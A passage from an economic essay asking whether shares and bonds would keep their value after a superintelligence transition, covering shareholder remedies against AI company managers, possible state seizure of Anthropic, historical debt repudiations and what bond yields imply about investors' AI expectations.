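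Delaware also limits who can sue over how the directors strike that balance. In a listed company, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so the saver would need about 2,000 people with holdings like hers to join the suit.

The shareholder would have a much better case if managers had moved the most capable model to a company they owned. That would breach their duty of loyalty, she could sue on the company's behalf without owning $2 million of shares, and a court could order them to return the model. Delaware's courts can act quickly when they need to. Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, and he did so in October, before the trial. Musk was one of the richest people in the world, but American courts could reach much of his property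 and he had no means of stopping them.

Shareholders would also need evidence for a lawsuit. They have some right to inspect company records, but the records might not show what an unreleased model can do or whom it works for. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code. If managers had the only superintelligent lawyer, they would have a further advantage in court.

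Selling the shares is easier because the saver doesn't have to win a court case or a vote. But she has to find a buyer who still expects to be paid. If everyone learned at the same time that managers were withholding the gains, the price would fall before she could sell, and she would get only the lower price.

Shareholders who sell in large numbers can put pressure on managers while the company needs to issue new shares or wants to pay its staff in them. Anthropic currently needs a lot of money. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and missing some payments could trigger defaults on other debts and put its access to computers at risk. Suppliers therefore have power too. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes, but they also rent computers to Anthropic, so they may have more influence over it than all the public shareholders who can vote. Both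 kinds of pressure would disappear if the company's AI could pay for or build everything the company needed.

### Asking the state for help

If those remedies failed, shareholders could ask the government to step in. Stokel-Walker reports that before OpenAI restructured, California's attorney general made it accept an agreement that confirmed the Foundation's power over directors and let its safety committee stop the release of a model. But the attorney general was protecting a charity's mission, and a committee that does its job well by halting a dangerous model may cost shareholders a lot of money. The safety committee might also struggle to do its job, since 80,000 Hours describes it as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff.

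A government strong enough to rescue the shareholders could also take the company for itself. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains why this might be cheap. The just compensation that the Constitution requires depends on what the government takes. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, taking all of them costs about $200 million, and taking a controlling 51% costs $102 million. At Anthropic, the government could control the whole board by taking only the founders' share and the trust's share, neither of which carries any right to profits. Porcaro thinks a court would still put some value on control, but perhaps far less than the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation.

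The saver would still own her twelve shares after such a seizure, and might receive no compensation. She could argue that the government had in effect taken her property too. Porcaro thinks this argument would be fairly weak if the company kept operating, because Anthropic had already warned investors that its controllers might act against their financial interests. The new controllers might still pay shareholders well, or they might use the company's best models for defence and earn nothing from them.

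A court might block the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills less than eight weeks after he had ordered it, and he returned them. The speed of that ruling is encouraging for shareholders who worry that judges would be too slow. But Truman had acted without Congress's approval and he obeyed the ruling, and a future case might differ on both points. Porcaro expects judges to be somewhat sceptical of a seizure of two special shares, though he thinks a government might take the risk in an emergency.

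Anthropic is already fighting the American government in court. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. So a company can still challenge the state in court, with mixed success. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

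The timing of any government seizure of the company matters a lot to shareholders. A government that took control early, while it still depended on taxpayers, lenders and courts, would have reasons to compensate them. It might have fewer reasons once the company's AI had made the government much stronger than everyone else. Shareholders could also lose out if the government waited too long, because managers might already be using the AI to put themselves beyond anyone's control.

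### Why investors still buy the shares

None of this has deterred investors. On 17 November 2026 Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. The next day it announced a sale of 980 million at $83 each, worth about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers must expect a payoff in at least some futures, but their purchases can't prove that shareholders' rights would hold in all of them.

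Suppose the shares are worthless unless those rights hold. If we ignore interest and any extra reward for risk, a buyer at $83 breaks even on these terms:

| Chance that the rights hold | What a share must be worth if they do |
|---|---|
| 90% | $92 |
| 50% | $166 |
| 10% | $830 |

At $830 a share, Anthropic would be valued at about $15 trillion, which is not absurd for a company that had built superintelligence. Someone could therefore think Lermen is 90% likely to be right about property rights and still buy the shares. Many buyers also plan to sell within a few years, so they don't need an opinion about what a court could do to a superintelligent company, as long as somebody else wants the shares when they sell.

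Some futures hardly affect the decision to buy shares in an AI company. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, or if nobody accepted money any more, an investor who had bought Anthropic shares would be no worse off than one who had bought Treasury bonds. A cautious investor who put a high probability on such an outcome might still buy the shares for the futures in which they paid off.

Buyers have also done well before without control. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to its voting shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Public benefit corporations may be different, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would discount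 Anthropic's stock because the company is one.

This is decent evidence that founders with special votes often treat outside investors well. But those founders had to keep their staff and customers and obey the courts, and many expected to raise more money. Their record is much weaker evidence of what managers would do once a superintelligence had removed those constraints.

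## What happened to financial claims in past revolutions and technological upheavals

There is no precedent for enforcing a financial claim against a superintelligence, but governments have cancelled almost every financial claim in a country, and new technology has made whole classes of property less important without any revolution. Both sides of the debate use this history. Lermen cites the Aztecs, Assadi the Bolsheviks, and Millidge the British landed aristocracy. In the cases with good figures, owners' losses ranged from modest to total, and owners usually recovered the most when the new rulers still needed something from them.

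### Two revolutions and a hyperinflation

Russia, China and Germany each destroyed most of the value of their government bonds within a few decades of one another, but owners of companies and land fared very differently in the three countries:

| | Government bonds | Companies and shares | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia after 1917 | Nothing for almost 70 years, then about 2% of the debt to British investors | Nothing for Russians; British owners shared in the 1986 settlement | Nothing for Russians |
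| China after 1949 | Little or nothing | 5% a year on an official valuation, from 1956 to 1966 | No compensation |
| Germany after 1923 | 2.5% of face value, or 12.5% for long-standing holders | Owners kept their shares, worth about a quarter of the pre-war value at the end of 1923 | Owners kept it, and most of their mortgage debt disappeared |

The Soviet government abolished private landownership in November 1917, seized banks and large companies over the following months, and in February 1918 annulled "all foreign loans, without exception". *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen, 2023) describes the dispute that followed as the longest in the history of government debt. The British claimants included servants, barbers and tailors. France had lent about 4.5% of its national wealth to the Russian Empire, partly because the French government had encouraged small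 savers to buy the bonds. After the war, French holders registered 1.6 million claims.

Tsarist bonds kept a substantial price in Paris long after the decree. In *Why Do Investors Still Hope*, Oosterlinck explains this as a "multidimensional peso problem", meaning that investors were pricing in several unlikely rescues, such as a Bolshevik defeat in the civil war or French compensation for savers. Bondholders who sold during those months recovered some money from claims that would pay nothing in their lifetimes.

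Courts gave claimants little help. The Soviet state was immune from lawsuits abroad, and in 1921 an English court upheld a Soviet decree that had expropriated a timber factory. Britain had just recognised the Soviet government to gain trade. With millions out of work, British manufacturers cared more about selling to Russia than about old bonds, and ministers listened to them.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union was earning less from oil exports and wanted to sell bonds in London, but the Bank of England would not allow it to sell them in sterling until it had resolved the old debts. So in 1986 Moscow let Britain pay claimants out of Russian money that had been frozen in British banks since the revolution. The 3,677 successful claimants eventually shared £62.4 million, or 55% of the face value of their bonds and property. That percentage ignores unpaid interest and seventy years of inflation,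 and Denza and Poulsen put the total at about 2% of what Russia had owed British investors.

Moscow also dropped a £2.05 billion claim against the British government for damage done by British troops in the Russian Civil War, and Britain gave up its investors' unrecovered claims. France received $400 million between 1997 and 2000, about 1% of what its creditors had claimed, according to *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success* in the left-wing magazine International Viewpoint.

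Even these small payments depended on some Russian money being in foreign banks, beyond the Bolsheviks' reach, and on Russia eventually wanting to borrow again. A superintelligence with overwhelming power might remove both conditions. However, Russia is close to the worst case on record. Bonin (2018), in *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, calls its repudiation exceptionally radical even among government defaults.

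China's Communists took landlords' land without compensation and by 1953 had redistributed more than two-fifths of the country's farmland. The campaign killed at least several hundred thousand people. The poorer peasants who received the land soon lost it too, because collective farms had absorbed nearly all of it by the end of 1956.

Factory owners did better than landlords, probably because the new government needed their experience. In 1956 it turned their firms into joint enterprises with the state and kept many of the owners on as managers. It also paid them 5% a year on their firms' official valuation, which was often low. The payments stopped in 1966, when the Cultural Revolution began, so an owner who collected all of them got about half of that valuation.

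Inflation had already destroyed the value of most domestic Chinese bonds before the Communists won. Foreign claimants had to wait until China wanted something from their governments. In 1979, as it opened to trade with the United States, China agreed to pay American owners of seized property $80.5 million, about 41% of the losses that an American commission had certified. Americans who held Chinese railway bonds from 1911 sued in Alabama and won about $41 million when China failed to appear, but the judge set the award aside after the American government sided with China. British bondholders got a settlement in 1987, which allowed China to sell bonds in sterling.

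Germany never repudiated its debts. It printed so much money that in November 1923 one new mark replaced a trillion old ones. German courts had long treated a paper mark as equal to a gold one. Later that month the highest court changed course and ruled that a borrower could not clear an old mortgage with worthless paper. A law of 1925 then fixed what creditors would get back, as a percentage of the original value in gold:

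| Claim | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
| Company bonds | 15% |
| Savings bank deposits | At least 12.5% |
| Government bonds | 2.5%, or 12.5% over many years for those who had bought before July 1920 |

The state was more generous to creditors when other debtors had to pay them than when it had to pay them itself. This is discouraging for a saver with a Treasury bond, because courts and parliament were working again in 1925 and still excused the government from almost all of its own debt.

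German shareholders went through a severe price collapse without losing their claims. In late 1922 the stock market valued the whole of Daimler at the price of 327 of its cars. By the end of 1923 shares had recovered to roughly a quarter of their 1913 value in gold, and anyone who had not needed to sell still owned part of a working company. Property owners kept their buildings and gained because their mortgage debts nearly disappeared, though rent controls left them little income and a new tax took some of the gain.

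The same asset could be the best one to own in one upheaval and the worst in another. Land held its value while German money did not, but land was the first thing revolutionaries took in Russia and China, where it was politically important and impossible to hide.

### How Japan bought out the samurai

Japan's upheaval was closer to a negotiation. The Meiji government, which took over from the last shogun in 1868, had to deal with the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the old regime's warrior class. These were financial claims in all but name, and by 1876 they took about a third of government revenue. In that year the government abolished them and gave the holders bonds worth between 5 and 14 years of income. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, gives the terms:

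| Yearly stipend | Number of people | Average value of bonds | Interest rate | Interest compared with the old income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 6% | 46–74% |
| Less than 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 7% | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders had been free to sell | 35,304 | 265 yen | 10% | About 100% |

The percentages favoured poorer samurai, but they still received less money than richer ones. The average holder of 7% bonds received 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. The 519 people at the top, mostly former lords, could live very well on less than half of their old income. A few dozen of them stayed among the richest people in Japan for decades.

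Most of the loss had happened before anyone received a bond. In less than two years, the new government cut the stipends of the defeated shogun's own retainers by about 82%. Many domains, the territories the lords had governed, cut the stipends of senior samurai by 90%. Total yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before the reforms to 14.5 million in bond interest afterwards, and rising prices soon reduced what that interest could buy. Nakamura concludes that although the exchange looked like compensation, it nearly cancelled the stipends.

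The government treated different groups largely according to their power. The lords had armies, and the government needed their agreement to take over their domains. In return, it set their personal incomes at a level that generally left them no poorer. It treated the moneylenders of Osaka, who had lent to the domains, much more harshly. It cancelled more than half of the domains' domestic debt and replaced much of the rest with bonds that traded at 16% or 54% of face value. In effect, about 80% of the debt disappeared, and several large lenders went bankrupt.

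Two groups of creditors fared better than the rest. Foreign lenders negotiated repayment in cash and received 3.45 million of the 4 million yen they were owed. Japan still wanted foreign credit, and it soon borrowed in London to help pay off the samurai. The government also quietly allowed the domains to repay more than 3.68 million yen to farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, because it feared an armed revolt if they lost the money.

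Good terms didn't always prevent revolt. About 92% of the bonds paying 10% interest went to Kagoshima, where the former government leader Saigo Takamori led the largest samurai rebellion of the period in 1877. Inflation after the rebellion lowered the price of everyone's bonds, including those of samurai who hadn't fought.

For the debate about AI, the Japanese case is probably the best model of a new ruler who wants to respect old claims without paying them in full. The moneylenders had valid contracts but, unlike the farmers, could not threaten a revolt, which suggests that holders should expect to do badly if their only argument is that the law is on their side.

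### British landowners during industrialisation

British landowners faced no political revolution, and they grew richer for most of the Industrial Revolution. A larger population needed more food, and the new industries needed coal and building sites. Even in 1880, about half of the richest people in Britain were landowners.

The worst damage to landowners came from railways and steamships, which most of them didn't own. These brought cheap grain from the American prairies, and the price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell by roughly a quarter on average and by much more in some grain-growing districts. Inheritance taxes then took a growing share of the large estates.

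Thomas Piketty estimates that British farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and less than a tenth of one year's income in 2010. Real national income grew more than a hundredfold over the same period, so the farmland as a whole could probably still buy more in 2010 than in 1700. Its owners kept a valuable asset while almost everything else became far more valuable, and Millidge expects the same for today's shareholders.

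What a family owned mattered as much as whether the law protected it. The family of the Dukes of Westminster owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still among the richest in Britain. An owner of wheat fields in eastern England had equally good legal title but might have had to sell. Neither could easily have predicted this in 1760.

Landowners also had time to sell some fields and buy railway shares, because more than a century passed between the first large cotton mills and the worst of the fall in rents. If the same change had taken five years, most landowners would have been trying to sell at once, and buyers would have known why they were selling.

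Holders of British government bonds kept their legal rights too. The government paid interest on its perpetual bonds through industrialisation and two world wars, and it repaid the last of them in 2015. But prices had risen about a hundredfold since 1900, so a family that had held £100 of these bonds since then got back £100 that bought only about as much as £1 had in 1900.

### Stock markets that closed

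People who expect shares to survive superintelligence often have the American stock market in mind, but it has been unusually successful. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, $1,000 would have grown, excluding dividends, to about $23,500 in America and about $1,800 in the median country.

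An earlier version, Goetzmann and Jorion's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, explains that the difference matters because researchers who use only American data are studying a market that survived, while most other countries went through political upheaval, war or financial crisis. The exchanges in Petrograd and Shanghai closed after the revolutions there, and those in Budapest and Prague closed when Communist governments nationalised the companies. A shareholder's average return up to the last day of trading can look respectable because it leaves out the near-total loss at the end.

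The stock exchanges in Germany and Japan stopped trading around the end of the Second World War but later reopened, and people who still had their shares benefited from the long booms that followed. Unlike exchanges that closed permanently, these reopened because the new authorities wanted private companies to exist.

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty tried to include such interruptions in a forecast for ordinary investors. According to LeCompte, they used returns from 39 developed countries to simulate a million 30-year holdings and found a 12.1% chance of losing money after inflation. With American data alone, the chance is close to zero. The 12.1% estimate reflects wars and depressions but not superintelligence, so it is best read as a minimum if a sudden transition would add to the usual risks.

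### What families kept after losing their property

Rich families have often stayed ahead for generations, even after a revolution, which seems to favour the view that today's owners would also stay ahead after a sudden transition. But a family can recover even if its old financial claims become worthless, so its recovery doesn't show that those claims kept their value. The studies also differ in what they measure.

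Slaveholders in the American South lost their legal claims to own other people after the Civil War of 1861–65. Such claims made up about half of all Southern wealth before the war, and the government paid no compensation except in the District of Columbia. Most slaveholders kept their land, though land prices in the Deep South fell by 60%. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

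*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to compare white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with a larger share in slaves had lost much more by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other households by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

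Ager and colleagues favour marriage and family connections as the explanation for the recovery. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own, and such ties helped people invest in new businesses or move into office jobs. Inherited business skill seems less important, because the recovery was similar in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers.

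Their result is about rank within the South, which as a whole fell far behind the North. When they compared Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, about a quarter of the fathers' extra losses remained among the sons in 1900, and about a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. The claims themselves never recovered. A bank that had lent against enslaved people, who often served as collateral for Southern mortgages, could not recover its loan from wealth the borrower's family later gained through marriage.

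The Chinese evidence is similar. *Persistence Through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) studies the grandchildren of the elite from before the Communist revolution. Land reform and the Cultural Revolution had largely removed the gap between elite and other families in their parents' generation. Yet the grandchildren of the elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. They inherited hardly any property from before 1949, so the paper attributes the recovery mainly to knowledge, values and family networks.

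Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, find that elite families also kept their status after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, while the regions that suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. Families that experienced more violence seem to have pushed their sons harder towards the civil service examinations. They could keep that ambition even after losing everything else, but it was useful only because the next dynasty still needed officials.

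In the longest study, *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched surnames from a 1427 tax survey of Florence with those of people who paid tax there in 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both lists, covering 52,000 modern taxpayers. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a 12% difference. When they reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the results were as strong.

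They can't trace actual family trees, and they miss families who left Florence or died out, although their checks suggest that this doesn't explain the result. The larger problem for an investor is that the effect is so small. They estimate the elasticity of wealth at between 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.03, if one family was fifty times richer than another in 1427, its descendants would be about 12% richer than the other family's today, because 50^0.03 is about 1.12. Remarkably, a trace of the old ranking survives, but almost all of the original advantage has gone.

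Part of the Florentine advantage may be inherited property, which could explain why wealth persisted more than earnings. The advantage is also partly occupational, since people are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if people with their surname had the same occupation in 1427.

If AI did all the work, a family's legal or medical training would no longer help it recover, though its connections might. Someone who knew the people in charge of an AI company or a government could do well after the transition even if her shares were void, because those people would be deciding who got what. But Southern families recovered partly by marrying into families who still had some money, and this would be much harder if everyone lost their property at once. So these studies are fairly good evidence that elites are resilient in a human economy, but poor evidence that their shares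 would survive a transition to superintelligence.

### What the new rulers needed

Every ruler in these cases was human and depended on other people's labour, taxes or credit. The Bolsheviks offered to recognise some of the old debts in 1921 because they needed loans during a famine. Mao's government needed factory managers, and Japan's government needed peaceful farmers and foreign lenders. If a superintelligence could do all the work and defend itself, whoever controlled it would have none of these reasons to pay. Recoveries of 2% in Russia or 41% for American owners in China could therefore overstate what holders of financial claims would get back.

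But governments also often cancelled claims out of financial need. Even the Western governments that demanded payment from the Bolsheviks accepted that Russia could not repay much of its debt for decades. Japan's government was spending a third of its revenue on stipends and wanted that money to modernise the country. Germany had been printing money because its taxes fell far short of its spending.

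If an economy had grown a hundredfold, its old debts would be tiny relative to income. Its new rulers could pay every bondholder in full more easily than Japan paid the samurai a fraction of what they had expected. Neither the Bolsheviks in 1918 nor the Chinese Communists in 1949 could have honoured the old claims so cheaply, so the historical record provides little evidence about whether rulers who could easily pay would choose to do so.

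## What bond and share prices say about the risk

If many investors thought superintelligence would make their claims worthless, they would demand much higher interest rates to lend for 30 years, so bond yields might show how seriously they take the possibility. In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates in this way to estimate when investors expect transformative AI. Their method also extends to claims that become void while their owners live on, though they didn't discuss that case.

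### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Faster expected growth raises interest rates, as the rule linking the two implies. Chow and colleagues calculate that, with impatience at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year lifts the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in their historical data.

Expected extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be dead have little reason to save. The essay's example is someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and otherwise expects her income to stay the same. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 and expect to repay $10.

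The historical evidence for a link between real yields and growth comes from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, some of which go back to 1985. When real yields were higher, the economy tended to grow faster over the next 10 to 20 years. But these four economies tend to grow and slow together, and many of the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) also used professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds, and got similar results.

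Evidence on extinction is thinner and comes mainly from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but nobody has measured how a shared fear of extinction affects interest rates.

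The 2023 essay also includes a simple model. Every year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. If it does, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The model gives these effects on the 30-year real interest rate:

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
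| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The predicted rate depends little on how dangerous the AI is. In the 45% case, raising the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake, and they thought the first was more likely. They were particularly confident that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years.

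The latest version of their paper dates from June 2026. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), who study long-run interest rates, it still argues that either rapid growth or a rogue AI would raise long-term real rates. But it also allows that AI could lower rates by making people less sure what they will be able to afford, since they may then save more as a precaution.

### Where yields stand in late 2026

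Real yields are much higher than when the argument first appeared. On 20 August 2026, the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, and no such sale has reached 3% since October 2001 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026) and had reached 2.95% by early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

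The 30-year real yield is only a rough guide to what investors expect from AI, because its level and its recent rise give different answers. The 2023 model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, so a yield of 2.97% suggests that investors see almost no chance of it. But the yield has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, the same model implies that investors' estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043 went from zero to a bit over 20%.

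There are also several other explanations for the rise:

- Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may expect an AI productivity boom, as reported by Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*.
- AI companies and governments are both borrowing heavily, which Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links to the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade across major economies.
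- Robin Brooks blames government deficits, and thinks lenders want compensation for the risk that public debt gets out of control.

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) supports his view with an episode in early November, when AI shares fell sharply because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen too, but they hardly moved. Figures in Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) imply that the ordinary 30-year yield fell by only about 0.05 percentage points that week. One week can't settle the question, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole rise in yields to expectations about AI.

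Basil Halperin still thinks yields rule out the extreme forecasts. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a March 2026 interview from the Mercatus Center, he calls comparing the two a "simple gut check". If investors expected growth of 30% a year, rates would rise so far that nobody could miss it. He admits that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to spot, even though such growth would be astounding. This seems right, so yields are better evidence about whether investors expect explosive growth than about whether they expect a large but ordinary boom.

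### Adding the chance that claims become void

A hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens if it has not happened yet, in this case that a claim becomes worthless. Suppose a perfectly safe bond yields r, the risky bond's hazard rate is h, and its holders would recover nothing. An investor who cares only about the average result would pay

[(1 − h)/(1 + r)]^T

for each dollar due in T years. The bond's yield is therefore (1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1, which is roughly r + h. If safe bonds yield 2.5%, the results are:

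| Hazard rate | Yield | Chance that the claim lasts 30 years | Price today of $1 due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 48 cents |
| 1% | 3.5% | 74% | 35 cents |
| 2% | 4.6% | 55% | 26 cents |
| 5% | 7.9% | 21% | 10 cents |
| 10% | 13.9% | 4% | 2 cents |

A 5% annual hazard rate adds about 5 percentage points to a bond's yield if holders expect to recover nothing, but only about 3 if they expect to recover 40% of the bond's value. American owners of property seized in China recovered roughly that share.

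A bondholder would pay nothing today for a payment due in a future where she is dead, has everything she wants, or has lost her bond to a new ruler. What she will pay for a future dollar depends on the amount she expects to receive multiplied by how much she will value money at that time. If she is dead or sated, money has no value to her. If the ruler has voided the bond, she may need money badly, but the bond pays nothing. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) proves that this product is zero for extinction and for unlimited abundance, and the same formula covers void claims.

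Nobody can therefore tell these fears apart by looking at the yield on one bond. A real yield of 7.9% could mean that investors expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, post-scarcity or repudiation, or a mix of these that adds up to 5%. It could also mean that they expect the economy to grow by 6.9% a year and have none of these fears.

Comparing asset prices helps a little to distinguish fear of extinction from fear of repudiation. Someone who fears extinction has no use for any asset afterwards, but someone who fears only that the government will stop paying would sell Treasury bonds and buy something the government couldn't cancel. Fear of repudiation should therefore raise the prices of such assets relative to bonds. It might also make people save more because they worry about being poor, which could lower the safe interest rate and hide part of the effect.

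The hazard rate is hard to estimate from today's yields mainly because nobody can observe the safe rate. If the safe rate is 1.6%, a yield of 2.97% means the hazard rate could be about 1.3%, which would give claims a 67% chance of lasting 30 years. If the safe rate is zero, the hazard rate could be 2.9% and the chance 42%. A hazard rate of 5% would require a safe rate of about −2.2%. Such rates are rare, but Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021.

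The hazard rate may also not be steady, since a rupture would most likely come during the transition itself. Suppose investors thought there was a 10% chance of claims becoming void within five years, and no risk after that. This would add about 1.1 percentage points to the yield on a 10-year bond but only 0.4 to the yield on a 30-year bond, which spreads the same risk over more years. If the bonds were otherwise alike, the 10-year bond should then yield more. On 13 November 2026 it yielded less, with ordinary 10-year Treasury bonds at 5.15% and 30-year bonds at 5.48%. Lenders usually want a higher yield for tying up their money longer, which could hide a small perceived risk of this kind. But it is very unlikely to hide a 50% chance, which by itself would put the 10-year yield almost 5 percentage points above the 30-year yield.

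### Why share prices are harder to read

A higher hazard rate lowers the price of shares as well as bonds, but for shares, faster expected dividend growth can offset the fall. A shareholding that pays $30 next year is worth $1,000 when interest rates are 6% and dividends grow by 3% a year. A 5% hazard rate cuts its value to about $350. If investors also expect dividends to grow by 8.6% a year for as long as the claim survives, the price returns to $1,000. The same share price is therefore consistent with investors expecting slow growth and no rupture, or a boom that will probably end in one.

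Faster growth can raise or lower share prices even without any hazard, as Chow and colleagues also point out. The price of AI shares, whether high or low, therefore can't show whether investors expect their property rights to survive.

### How yields move when AI companies release new models

If yields reflect beliefs about AI, they should change when investors learn something new about it. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had already tried the model.

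Yields move all the time, so the two economists checked how often random dates would give a change this large. They drew 5,000 sets of dates from the same years and adjusted for the many maturities they had tested. A result like this would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days either side. When they instead kept the release dates fixed and shifted the series of yields backwards or forwards, the figures were 8% and 15%. This is decent evidence of a short-term reaction but weak evidence of a lasting one.

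They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to speed up AI, and for those the chance of a fluke drops to 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three removes the statistical significance.

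The 2023 essay implies the opposite. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.9 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9%. Since the 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, the safe rate would have been about −1.4%. It seems more likely that the model leaves something out.

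Andrews and Farboodi can also test whether the change reflects only beliefs about extreme outcomes. If investors become less worried about extinction, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity should gain by the same percentage, because investors could use neither if they were dead. Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, which suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation. Fear that both kinds of bond would be cancelled would also leave their relative price unchanged. Fear that the government would inflate its debts away would make ordinary bonds fall relative to inflation-linked ones, but the releases seem to have had the opposite effect.

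Several explanations would let yields fall while investors grow more optimistic about AI:

- AI could enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more. This is close to the argument in "Hedging the Singularity".
- The gains could go mostly to rich people, who save a large part of any extra wealth.
- Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

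*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond investment company PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in yields around AI model releases to investors asking for less compensation for holding long bonds. That is nearly the opposite of a fear of rupture. The paper says that bondholders "effectively have a long position in AI", meaning they gain when AI does well. But Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of insurance against an American default barely changed around the releases, which counts somewhat against PIMCO's explanation. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares also behaved mostly as they did on random dates.

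Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed an earlier version in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered "No", because falling yields pointed to lower growth or less risk. The new version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because yields on bonds unrelated to AI move when a better model appears. Both readings can be partly right, since investors can react to AI without expecting anything extreme.

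#### Models that anyone can download

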